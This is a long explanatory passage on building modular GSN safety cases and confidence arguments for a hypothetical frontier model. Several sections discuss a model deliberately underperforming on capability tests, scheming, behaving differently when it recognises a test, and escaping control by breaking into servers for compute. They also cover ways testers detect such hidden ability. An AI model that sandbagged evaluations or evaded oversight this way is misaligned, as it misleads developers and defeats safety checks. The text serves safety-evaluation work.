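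Top also has private goals, which authors of other modules cannot cite. G2, G3 and G4 are the claims that the biological, cyber and autonomy risks from Model M, respectively, are acceptable during deployment. In this first version of the argument, an away goal supports each of these claims. For example, Cyber G1 supports Top G3.

The original argument had a single goal, G10, that elicitation brought out Model M's full ability. The developer has split it into Elicitation G1, about the testers' effort, and Integrity G1, about deliberate underperformance by the model. The developer has also moved two contexts to the Deployment module and made them public: C5, which lists the user's tools, and C6, which limits deployment to six months. All three domain teams cite these contexts, so a change to the length of deployment has to be made only once.

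None of the shared modules contains a claim about danger on its own. Fenn and colleagues noticed the same thing in the aircraft case, where modules about physical parts often contained only guarantees, and a safety argument emerged only when they connected the modules.

Each module has an interface, which tells other authors what they can take from it and what it needs in return. Under SCSC's rules, the Cyber module's interface would contain the following:

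| Part of the interface | Content for the Cyber module |
|---|---|
| Public goals | G1 |
| Goals that still need support from another module | None |
| Context that applies to the public goals | C1 to C4 and C7, plus C5 and C6 from Deployment |
| Public evidence and other public context | None |
| Citations of other modules | Elicitation G1, Integrity G1 and G2, Deployment G1 |

A module's interface has to include all the context that applies to a public goal, even context inherited from higher up. Kelly gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the severe effects that undeclared assumptions can have when engineers reuse a component.

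A developer can publish different interfaces for different readers. SCSC mentions doing this to protect commercial secrets, but an AI developer could also use it to withhold information that might help an attacker. For example, the biology team could publish Bio G1 and its context without the test questions. An outside reader could then see what the team claims but not judge whether the questions were good, so someone independent would still need to see the full module.

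Fenn and colleagues advise making as few goals public as possible. Whenever an author changes a public goal, somebody has to check every module that cites it. But fewer public goals leave other authors with less to reuse.

SCSC defines two views of a modular argument. The argument view is the ordinary diagram of one module's contents. The architecture view shows only the modules and their connections, without the goals and evidence. For Model M, it would have seven boxes, with arrows from Top to the three domain modules and from each of those to the three shared modules. One arrow can represent several citations, so the architecture view is useful for finding out which teams depend on each other but not for checking the reasoning.

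### When a claim does not fit its new context

The elicitation team first worked with the cyber team. It gave Model M a web browser, a way to run code and scaffolding for hacking tasks, then tuned the setup until three consecutive rounds brought no improvement. In the Elicitation module, "the proxy tasks" therefore means the discovery and exploitation suites, and "any user in scope" means a technical non-expert with $1,000. Assumption A1, about these users' fine-tuning data, also applies.

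The biology team now cites Elicitation G1. The wording is identical, as the standard requires, but in the Bio module the proxy tasks are questions about biological weapons and the user is a biology novice. Scaffolding built for hacking does little to help a model answer those questions. Suppose Model M scores 42% on them with the cyber team's setup, below a pass mark of 50%. It might score 58% after testers fine-tune it on biology texts and let it search research papers. Bio G1 would then lose its support, but a biology team that relied on the cyber setup would not discover this.

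The context of the supporting goal has to cover everything in the context of the goal it supports. Checking only whether the two contexts contradict each other would miss the problem, because the elicitation can have been excellent for hacking and poor for biology without any contradiction. SCSC gives a simpler example, in which one goal has to hold seven days a week and the goal offered in support applies only from Monday to Friday, so even perfect evidence for those five days would not be enough.

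Software can record that an author considers two contexts consistent, but it cannot easily check whether one covers the other. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates GSN into a machine-readable vocabulary that includes a "consistent with" relation between contexts. This relation is symmetric, so if context A is consistent with context B, then B is consistent with A, whereas coverage works in only one direction. For example, an elicitation claim for users with fine-tuning access also covers users without it, but the reverse is not true.

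Fenn and colleagues found agreement between contexts "extremely problematic" in practice. Teams working on different parts of the aircraft's software described their contexts in different terms, so the contexts rarely matched directly. They also found that an author must check the contexts below a public goal as well as those above it. In their example, a goal stated that the computer kept applications apart, but a context further down limited the evidence to two partitions, p and q. Elicitation G1 would have the same fault if a context beneath it limited the last rounds of tuning to discovery tasks.

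One remedy is to name the tasks and the user in the goal. The elicitation team would then have three public goals, one for each domain, and the biology team could not cite the cyber goal by mistake. Each goal would need its own evidence, so the teams would share less. They could still share claims that are the same in every domain, such as that the fine-tuning software worked and that everyone tested the same version of Model M.

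Alternatively, the biology team could keep the cyber evidence and argue that the difference does not matter. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) asks authors to justify any difference between the basis of their evidence and the context of their claim. The team might show that Model M performs as well on a sample of biology questions with the cyber setup as with a setup designed for biology. In the example above, that comparison would have shown the gap between 42% and 58%.

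### Abilities that combine across domains

To survive outside its developer's control, Model M would need computers to run on. Suppose the autonomy team assumes that the model would have to rent them, tests whether it can earn money online and finds that it can't. If the model could break into other people's servers, it could get computers without paying, and the autonomy argument would rest on a false assumption.

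The autonomy team needs a separate goal, "Model M cannot obtain computing by breaking into servers", with its own tests. Citing Cyber G1 would not be enough, because that goal is about a technical non-expert attacking one target, whereas a model looking for any server could try many. At the 4.9% upper bound from the tests, a model that tried 100 independent targets would have a 99% chance of at least one success, at a cost of up to $100,000 in computing. It might also need less skill than an apprentice, since some servers have very poor security.

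Kelly rejects the idea that a modular safety case cannot deal with the behaviour of a whole system, but he says that combinations and interactions need modules of their own. Model M's developer could add an Interaction module with an argument for each pair of domains:

| Domains | How one ability could add to the other | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and autonomy | The model breaks into servers instead of paying for them | Ask the model to obtain computing on a practice network by any method |
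| Cyber and biology | The model steals unpublished research | Give the model harmless stand-ins for such research before a biology test |
| Autonomy and biology | The model runs a long project with little human direction | Have the model manage a long project in harmless biology |

Three domains have only three pairs and one combination of all three. Ten domains would have 45 pairs, so a developer would have to decide which ones to test. Having many modules can also distract readers from the main argument, as Fenn and colleagues found. Their remedy was to place modules inside other modules, where outside authors could not cite them directly. The arguments for individual pairs could likewise go inside the Interaction module.

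Several acceptable risks can also add up to an unacceptable one without any interaction between them. Suppose the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of severe harm over the whole deployment and estimates a 0.04% chance in each domain. Each figure is well below the limit, but together they come to about 0.12%. This is why *Safety case template for frontier AI* includes side-claim C1.x, about the breakdown into risk areas. Model M's developer would split that claim into two goals in Top:

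- G5: The biological, cyber and autonomy domains include every major risk from Model M.
- G6: The combined risk from the three domains, including their interactions, is acceptable.

Top G6 would cite the Interaction module. It could not rest on the three domain modules alone, because each was written without considering the three domains together.

Shared modules also make errors in the domain claims correlated. Suppose each of the three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one claim is wrong but only a 0.1% chance that all three are. If poor elicitation is the only possible cause and affects every domain alike, there is a 10% chance that all three claims are wrong, and otherwise none is. In this example, sharing a module makes it less likely that any claim is wrong but a hundred times more likely that all three are, so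 a reviewer with little time should start with the shared modules.

A deeper difficulty in applying the method to AI is that modular arguments need a system designed with properties such as independence in mind (Bate and Kelly, 2003). Avionics engineers can divide a computer's memory so that one application cannot disturb another, and then argue about each application separately. Model M has no such divisions, even when the argument about it is split into modules, because the same weights produce its answers about biology and its attempts at hacking.

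Retraining limits how much work a modular argument can save. If the developer extends deployment from six months to nine, the change starts in the Deployment module and each team checks whether its claims still hold. But further training Model M on computer code might also change its abilities in biology and autonomy, so the old test results in every domain are in doubt. Unlike an aircraft engineer who replaces one application, the developer cannot assume that the effects of retraining stay within one module.

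### Claims that support each other in a circle

The integrity team must support Integrity G1, the claim that Model M did not hide ability in the tests. Deliberately failing a test to mislead the developer would be a form of scheming, so the team cites Autonomy G2, the claim that Model M cannot scheme. The autonomy team supports Autonomy G2 with low scores on tests of stealth and situational awareness, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low scores are evidence of inability only if the model was trying, so the autonomy team cites Integrity G1.

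The two claims now depend on each other, which is the kind of loop that GSN forbids. A model that hid its ability in every test, including the tests for scheming, would produce the same scores and diagram as a model that lacked it.

The loop is hard to notice in the argument view of either module, because each branch ends in an away goal that another team has apparently supported. In the architecture view, the connection between Autonomy and Integrity has an arrowhead at both ends, but Kelly points out that two modules can support each other without circular reasoning if the citations belong to separate branches. For example, there would be no loop if the autonomy team cited only Integrity G2, about faulty tools and other common causes. A reviewer therefore has to follow the individual goals to find a loop.

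gsn2x's *Basic usage* describes a program that draws GSN diagrams from text files and automatically checks for circular support, by default across all modules. It can follow only the connections entered in those files. If the autonomy team wrote "Model M did its best in these tests" as an assumption instead of citing Integrity G1, the program would find no loop, but the reasoning would be just as circular. A reviewer should therefore also check the assumptions for claims that other teams are trying to prove.

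To break the loop, the developer has to support one of the two claims with evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Integrity G1 is the better choice because all three domain teams need it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests two kinds of evidence:

- **Fine-tuning.** The template argues that a scheming model could not keep its scores low through supervised fine-tuning unless its abilities had suddenly jumped.
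- **Scaling trends.** Testers compare models of different sizes from the same family. If performance has risen smoothly with size, a sudden jump is less likely.

The developer could also use the trend to check directly whether Model M is hiding abilities. If the scores of smaller models too weak to scheme predict a score of about 12% for Model M, and it scores 12%, it could have hidden a higher ability only by working out the expected score and matching it. A score of 3% would be suspicious. This check is weaker for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, because the smaller models' scores would not predict them.

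Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, but both are independent of the circular argument. Once the integrity team has supported Integrity G1 with this evidence, it can delete its citation of Autonomy G2. The autonomy team can keep citing Integrity G1, provided the fine-tuning also covered the tests for stealth and situational awareness. Without that coverage, the argument would no longer be circular, but it would have a context mismatch.

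### Replacing an inability claim with safeguards

Suppose that three months after release, a new kind of scaffolding lets Model M solve discovery tasks, so Cyber G1 is no longer true. The developer may still be able to keep the cyber risk acceptable by refusing dangerous requests, monitoring users and closing accounts, but it must work out how much of the safety case it has to rewrite.

The version with away goals requires an edit to Top, because Top G3 cites Cyber G1 by name. Fenn and colleagues call such links "hard-wired" and recommend contracts instead. With a contract, Top G3 refers to a contract module, and only that module names the goals that provide support. If the support changes, the developer rewrites the contract without editing Top. An author who does not yet know where support will come from can mark a goal as "to be supported by contract" and name the contract later.

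Kelly's original contracts were tables that listed the matched goals and the context both sides had agreed on. When Fenn and colleagues tried to use such tables for the aircraft's software, they had trouble fitting in all the necessary information. The tables had no place for the reasoning that connected two goals, and they were separate from the diagram, so the group began to write contracts in GSN. SCSC now accepts tables for simple matches and recommends a contract module where the connection needs an argument.

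A contract module is the only place where an author may put support beneath an away goal, and only beneath one that represents a goal in need of support. It has no interface and no public goals of its own. This is how the developer would change the cyber contract:

| Part of the contract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Away goal that needs support | Top G3: Cyber risk from Model M is acceptable during deployment | The same |
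| Strategy | Argument by inability | Argument by safeguards |
| Away goals that provide support | Cyber G1 | Safeguards G1: Safeguards keep technical non-experts from getting apprentice-level help with attacks from Model M; Deployment G1 |
| Goal about context | The context of Cyber G1 covers the context of Top G3 | The contexts of Safeguards G1 and Deployment G1 cover the context of Top G3 |

SCSC sets out four checks for a contract. The contract's author (1) matches the goals that need support with goals that offer it, (2) checks that their contexts are compatible, (3) confirms that every cited element exists, and (4) judges whether the support is sufficient. The new cyber contract could easily fail the second check. Under C5, users can fine-tune Model M, which might remove its refusals. If the safeguards team tested only the ordinary chat product, its claim does not cover users with fine-tuning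 access.

The developer could respond by withdrawing that access and changing C5. The Bio and Autonomy modules also use C5, but their claims would still hold, because tests that gave users more tools also cover users with fewer, as long as nothing else has changed.

The replacement works only because of how the developer worded Top G3. If it said "Model M cannot help anyone attack software", no safeguard could support it, since a model that refuses to help still has the ability. Kelly advises authors to cite the property that a module achieves rather than how the module achieves it. Here the property is acceptable cyber risk, and inability is one way to achieve it. Top G1 has to follow the same rule, because a safety case with the top claim "Model M lacks dangerous capabilities" would fail as soon as one domain claim failed.

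General wording also has a drawback, because the developer has to settle the definition of "acceptable" before anyone knows whether the inability claim will hold. Otherwise the developer could relax the definition when it writes the new contract, and the top claim would remain in place only because its meaning had changed.

Other modules may also depend on the claim that failed. The cyber and autonomy argument in the Interaction module assumed that Model M was poor at hacking. Safeguards that block user requests may not stop a model that acts on its own initiative, so the developer has to test the combination of cyber and autonomy capabilities again. Module interfaces help identify affected arguments because they list every citation of Cyber G1, but they omit arguments that rely on it without citing it.

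Deployment G1, that the weights stay on the developer's servers, also becomes much more important. While Model M was incapable, someone who stole the weights would have gained little at first. Once its safety depends on refusals and monitoring, a thief could run a copy without either. For the same reason, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy it and pass it on. The safety case for a published model therefore needs more foresight than one for a model that the developer can withdraw.

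Keeping Top unchanged could mislead anyone who reads only that module. The sentence "Cyber risk from Model M is acceptable during deployment" used to be supported by an argument that the model could not help attackers, and is now supported by an argument that other measures stop a capable model from doing so. SCSC suggests keeping an index of which version of each module belongs to the current safety case. If the developer publishes that index with Top, readers can at least see that the contract has changed.

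## How does the argument show how far its evidence can be trusted?

An inability argument can fail because the model is more capable than its developer thinks, or because the testing was poor. The argument for Model M has so far mixed claims about the model, such as G6 (Model M cannot solve a discovery task), with claims about the testing, such as G10 (elicitation brought out the model's full ability). *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed separating the two kinds of claim. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system, and a confidence argument beside it gives the reasons for trusting each step and each piece of evidence. GSN links the two arguments with an assurance claim point (ACP), a small black square whose label points to the relevant part of the confidence argument.

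### Why argue risk and confidence apart?

Hawkins and colleagues start from the ways software tests mislead people. The test cases may leave out part of what the software has to do, or the program that marks the results may have a fault. Testers may skip steps, test the wrong version or corrupt the results afterwards. These problems can lead people to believe false claims about the software, though they don't make it more dangerous. An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence.

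Authors who argue about both hazards and test quality in one diagram tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The diagram grows until reviewers struggle to trace a hazard to the evidence about it, and the authors overlook missing steps.

The remedy is to require every goal in the safety argument to be about the system, and to allow test reports and their contents only in solutions and contexts. Eight of Model M's 19 goals break this rule because they are about the tests, the tasks or the list of risk models. Without them, the main argument has 11 goals, four of which need new wording. For instance, G14 describes what the discovery report found. It could be reworded as "Model M's chance of solving a discovery task in 100 attempts is at most 4.9%", with the report still beneath it.

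A drawback of the smaller diagram is that the goals moved out of it include G8, which claims that no proxy task is harder than the part of a real attack it stands for. Without G8, Model M's failures are only weak evidence about real attacks. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, keep such claims inside the argument as side-claims, so that the premises together guarantee the conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most steps in a safety case only make the conclusion probable, and they use the confidence argument to explain why it is probable enough. For an inability argument, leaving G8 in the main diagram seems safer, because a reviewer who reads only that diagram should still see it. Moving it out does show more clearly how the marks work.

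### Where the marks go in Model M's argument

SCSC allows an ACP on either kind of arrow, or on an element that refers to a document, such as a solution. An ACP on an element concerns trustworthiness (whether the document is free from errors), while one on an arrow concerns appropriateness (whether the document or claim is suitable for this use). The confidence argument can be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in another module. If it is in another module, the ACP's label includes the module's name, as in "ACP1[Confidence]".

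For the discovery branch, the developer marks the evaluation report, the link from result to claim, and the list of risk models. The link has two steps, so it needs two marks:

| Mark | Position | What the confidence argument must show | Goals that move there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP1 | On Sn1, the discovery report | The report accurately records tests of the right model | G11, G19 |
| ACP2 | On the arrow from G6 to G14 | Model M failed the tasks because it cannot do them | G10, G18 |
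| ACP3 | On the arrow from G3 to S2 | A model that fails the tasks cannot help find real flaws | G8, G16 |
| ACP4 | On the arrow from S1 to a new context, C8: List of risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to attack software | G2, G12 |

ACP3 has to go above strategy S2 because the goals below S2 together support G3 in a single inference. According to SCSC, a mark on only one of the arrows below a strategy is ambiguous.

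A confidence argument has three parts: support for the marked step, a search for assurance deficits, and reasons for accepting the deficits that remain. For each remaining deficit, the author argues that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety case would survive if it did, or both. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump whose design document might contain errors introduced by a word processor. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such errors and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a wrong design.

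If the discovery report is wrong, nothing else in the argument would show that Model M can find flaws, so the developer can seldom argue that the rest of the case would still hold.

### Trusting the evaluation report

To support ACP1, the developer can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested with one of the weights it released. The ten easy control tasks (G19) are evidence that the tools worked.

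The marking needs more care. A program decides whether each of the 6,000 discovery runs succeeded. Suppose reviewers mark a random sample of 200 runs by hand and find no mistakes. By the formula for zero successes, applied here to zero mistakes, up to 1.5% of the program's marks could be wrong, or about 90 runs. A single success that the program missed would leave G6 without support. The developer would learn more by giving the program correct solutions to all 60 tasks, written in several different ways, and checking that it accepts every one.

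### From a failed test to a missing ability

An accurate report can still understate what a model can do, for instance if the testers spent too little on each run.

The elicitation log is the main evidence for ACP2. Suppose Model M solved 4% of the tuning tasks with a plain prompt, 8% with better prompts, 13% with scaffolding and 15% after fine-tuning, and three more rounds of work did not raise the score. The final score is nearly four times the first, so a developer who had stopped at the plain prompt would have badly underestimated the model. The lack of further gains suggests that the testers were near the limit of the model's ability, but they may just have run out of ideas.

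A second team could start from scratch without seeing the first team's methods. G10 would be more credible if that team reached 16%, but false if it reached 25%, and the developer would then have to repeat the evaluation with the better method. In a checklist for finding weaknesses in inability arguments, Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to counter overconfidence.

The developer can also try its elicitation method on a model whose ability it already knows. It could train a copy of a more capable model to fail discovery tasks unless the prompt contains a secret word, then ask testers who don't know the word to recover the ability. If they recovered only half of it, the 15% for Model M might also be far too low. Success would be weaker evidence, because an ability the developer has deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one no tester has seen. The evidence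 against deliberate underperformance from fine-tuning and scaling trends also belongs under ACP2.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. The developer can't detect such a difference with the 60 evaluation tasks, because Model M solved none of them, so it has to use tuning tasks, which Model M sometimes solves. It could present 150 of these as numbered exercises and another 150, chosen at random, as requests within an ordinary software project. Suppose Model M solves 21 of the exercises (14%) and 24 of the ordinary-looking requests (16%). The observed difference is two percentage points, but with so few tasks the true difference could be as large as ten. Testers can also search the transcripts for remarks about being in a test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

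### From the proxy tasks to real attacks

For ACP3, the developer can cite the expert review (G16). The specialists judged how hard the tasks look to people, but different things may be difficult for models.

More direct evidence would come from testing several models twice, once on the proxy tasks and once in a trial where people attempt a harmless version of the real activity with or without the model's help. The models that fail the tasks matter most, because the danger is a model that fails them but still helps people. Suppose six models fail the discovery suite and none of them improves the participants' results. By the formula for zero successes, as many as 39% of the models that fail could still help people. Each additional model needs another such trial, so developers are likely to have little of this evidence when they decide.

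A study of people using a model can also support an inability claim without any proxy tasks. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues cited a RAND red-team study as evidence that the language models of the time did not appear useful for developing bioweapons. Those models are now more than two years old. The study also can't validate a set of test questions unless the same models have answered them.

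Two items on Barrett and colleagues' checklist apply to ACP3. The first is confirmation bias, and the checklist's example is a developer that notices its chosen proxy task is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one. The second is a word that changes meaning between claims. For example, "uplift" might mean any useful help in the top claim but apprentice level in the claim about test results.

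### The list of risk models

Hawkins and colleagues put the same kind of mark on the insulin pump's list of hazards, because one missing hazard could invalidate the claim that the pump is safe. Model M's developer has an outside review that named no easier route (G12). But a reviewer who starts from the developer's list may miss the same routes the developer missed, so it is better to have two teams write separate lists.

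The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many routes both teams missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the teams found 14, so about one is missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to think of. Two teams that have read the same papers will probably miss the same routes, which makes the estimate too low. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues suggest including at least one route that nobody discusses in the literature.

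### Weighing the deficits together

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with a deficit. Applied to Model M, the developer could:

- change the system, for example by removing training data about software flaws;
- change how people may use it, for example by withdrawing fine-tuning access;
- add an independent line of support to the safety argument, such as a larger user study;
- strengthen the confidence argument, for example by adding industrial control systems to the test suites.

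The developer could always find more deficits, so Hawkins and colleagues propose matching the effort on each to the risk it creates. That risk depends on how likely the marked step is to be false and how much that would weaken the argument. A large safety case may have too many steps to write a confidence argument for each, so they suggest starting with the steps that account for most of the reduction in risk.

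Someone also has to check for deficits that the confidence arguments share. If the same five people wrote the proxy tasks, tuned the prompts and checked the marking, one mistaken belief about how Model M works could affect ACP1, ACP2 and ACP3, even though each confidence argument might look adequate alone.

Developers also have a motive to find their own evidence convincing. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be given the explicit task of finding flaws. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a "risk case", which explains why the system may be dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but a risk case might still expose a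 weak proxy task or a poor search for risk models.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

A decision-maker may want a single number for how likely the top claim is to be true. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an option, giving each claim in the GSN diagram a probability and combining these probabilities up to the top claim. This makes the diagram a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims connected to it. Clymer and colleagues note that engineers have evaluated safety cases for some NASA spacecraft in this way.

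They give one rule for claims that must all be true and another for alternatives:

- P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)
- P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

P(A | B) is the probability of claim A if claim B is true, and P(A | not B) is its probability if B is false. If the claims are independent, both probabilities equal P(A).

If an argument needs five independent subclaims and a reviewer gives each a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true and the argument holds is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The chance that the model is safe could be quite different, because the model may be harmless even if a subclaim is false and the argument fails. A reviewer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the top claim is true even when the argument fails should put the overall chance that it is true at 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.90, or about 98%.

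Even if the top claim, G1, is true, the model may still be unsafe, because G1 covers only one kind of attacker and, under C7, allows a 5% chance of success.

When an argument needs all its subclaims to be true, assuming they are independent is cautious. Five independent subclaims that are each 95% likely to be true have a 77% chance of all being true. If the five are either all true or all false, that chance rises to 95%. In the worst case, where no two can be false at the same time, it is 75%, only slightly less than 77%.

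Assuming independence is risky when an argument offers alternative reasons for the same claim. Suppose the developer offers fine-tuning results and scaling trends as separate reasons to believe that Model M did not hide its ability, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If they are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But whatever makes the fine-tuning results misleading could also distort the trend. If the trend has only a 50% chance of being sound when the fine-tuning results are not, the combined figure falls to 90%. If they always fail together, it is 80%, and the second reason adds nothing. The "or" rule therefore requires an estimate of how well one kind of evidence works when the other has failed, which is hard to measure.

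### Objections to the numbers

The fullest criticism of such calculations is NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), which reviewed twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used related theories that separate disbelief from uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers proposing these techniques supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples where the same technique would give an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the twelve. For two of the other techniques, the papers contained no example they could reproduce, and for the last, the example gave no suitable basis for a counterexample.

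One common fault was that the calculation could mask missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a reviewer uses a weighted average and scores the three goals under S2 in the original argument from 1 to 5, giving G6 and G8 a 5 and G9, about help from a person, a 1. With equal weights the average is 3.7, which looks respectable even though G3 has lost a claim it needs. Multiplying probabilities avoids this fault because the product can never be higher than the probability of the weakest claim.

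Some techniques also gave answers that depended on how finely the author had divided the hazards. Multiplying probabilities can have the same problem. Two goals at 95% each give a combined probability of about 90%. If the author splits each goal into five smaller ones and reviewers again assign 95% to every one, the result falls to about 60%, although the evidence is the same. Reviewers should give the smaller goals higher probabilities, but people may not be able to tell 95% from 99% reliably.

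Only two of the techniques had other empirical support, and Graydon and Holloway found both studies weak. In one, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers typically differed from theirs by about one point, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the technique. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but this is what they expected rather than a measurement of accuracy.

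Graydon and Holloway conclude that quantified confidence needs more validation before anyone relies on it to approve a critical system. Practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively.

### A trial on the published cyber argument

Barrett and colleagues nevertheless tried to calculate confidence in an inability argument, using Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that confidence cannot be reduced to a single attribute. In their method, the author first builds an argument whose steps are logically valid and whose evidence is strong enough. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference may fail.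 The author must refute each defeater, change the system or argument to deal with it, or accept what is left as a residual doubt. Only an argument that has passed these checks gets probabilities, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby think the NASA criticism mostly does not apply to their method.

Barrett and colleagues applied the calculation to a part of *Safety case template for frontier AI* that they had expanded themselves. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It is about monitoring and emergency procedures, so the trial says little about proxy tasks, but the arithmetic is the same for any claim. The probabilities are illustrative:

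| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim, that the three activities follow one another without delay, has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all the confidences gives about 0.17. The alternative "sum of doubts" method subtracts the total of the seven doubts (0.4, 0.2 and so on) from 1. The doubts add up to 1.5, so this method gives no confidence.

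Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, with either method, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to reach 95% confidence in the whole claim. A complete safety case has far more than seven components, and 95% may not be enough for the most severe risks. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

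They also state, incorrectly, that the sum of doubts assumes independent claims. It gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related, and it is exact when no two of them can be false together. This makes it the more useful of the two methods for Model M, where one fault in the testing could affect several claims. When confidence is high, its limit is also only slightly lower than the product (75% compared with 77% for five subclaims).

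Both methods penalise thoroughness, because a developer who adds an honest claim about an extra source of doubt always gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. Assurance 2.0 lets the author adjust the figures to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective.

### Where the probabilities come from

The seven inputs were invented, and a real safety case needs a way to estimate them. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a Delphi panel, in which experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel repeated the process until the estimates were close together, up to a limit of five rounds.

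On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a limited test, because someone who always gives the average rate is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual events. The final estimate also gave most weight to the copies that had changed their answers least, which is odd in a procedure designed to let experts learn from each other.

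The panel then estimated the chance that each defeater in the cyber template was a real problem. These are the ones that concern the tests:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers have datasets that undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Testers have limited knowledge of how others improve the model | 62% |
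| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

If these figures were right and the defeaters independent, the chance that none of them applied would be less than 1%. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the safety case would deal with most of them. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only about four to seven percentage points. They count this consistency as a strength, but a panel made of one model can repeat the same mistake every time. The 19% is a language model's estimate about whether language models scheme, and it should carry little weight in ACP2.

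### More modest uses of probability

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little trust in the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons. In the monitoring example, Barrett and colleagues supposed that refuting a doubt about detection would raise one input from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. They supposed that refuting a doubt about the shutdown procedure would raise another input from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise overall confidence from 17% to 20%. A team that could investigate only one doubt should probably choose the one about detection, unless it would take much more effort.

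Probabilities can also help a developer judge how much its evidence contributed. Suppose a reviewer was 90% sure that a small model like Model M was harmless before seeing any results, and is 92% sure afterwards. The reviewer's final confidence is high, but the tests raised it by only two percentage points. Barrett and colleagues adopt Assurance 2.0's advice to compare confidence before and after the evidence, and to prefer new evidence that differs in kind from the existing evidence.

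For example, suppose the reviewer is 80% confident in G3 after Model M fails the discovery suite. Model M would probably also fail a second suite run with the same scaffolding, even if G3 were false, because poor elicitation would affect both results. If the chance of failing the second suite is 99% when G3 is true and 95% when it is false, a second failure raises confidence only to 81%. In a large user study, the chance that nobody succeeds might be 95% if G3 is true and 40% if it is false, so that result would raise confidence from 80% to 90%.

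Bloomfield and Rushby advise that when a probability matters to the decision, the claim should state it and the argument should support it. G14 does this, because its 4.9% is a statement about Model M that the developer can support with 6,000 runs and a reviewer can recalculate. A reviewer's 95% confidence in G8, by contrast, is a judgement about expert opinion, and another reviewer could reasonably write 70%.

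## What happens to the argument when models gain the capability?

Every element so far gives a reason to believe the top claim about Model M, or to trust the reasons for it. SCSC's dialectic extension adds a notation for reasons against a claim. Developers of leading models could have used it often in 2025 and 2026, when several inability claims about their models became false or impossible to defend.

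### How GSN records an objection

An objector adds a new element to the diagram and draws a Challenges link from it to whatever they dispute. The new element is either a solution, which refers to counter-evidence, or a goal, which states a counter-claim. A challenge that uses a counter-claim is incomplete until the counter-claim has its own argument and evidence. If the challenge succeeds, the author marks the disputed part as defeated with a cross.

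An objector can challenge any element or arrow, but has to choose the right one. SCSC warns that people easily attack a piece of evidence that is perfectly valid, when the real fault lies in how the argument uses it. Here is one challenge to each kind of target in Model M's argument:

| Target | Counter-evidence | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: Sn1, the discovery report | A log showing that the testers ran an older version of Model M | The report is about the wrong model | The reasoning, which new tests could support |
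| Inference: the step from G10, G11 and G14 up to G6 | A study in which similar models did much better when each attempt began with notes from the last | A hundred separate failures don't show that a user with 100 attempts will fail | The report, which is accurate |
| Claim: G3, that Model M cannot help a non-expert find flaws | A trial in which 4 of 20 data analysts found apprentice-level flaws with Model M's help | G3 is false | Possibly the whole test report |

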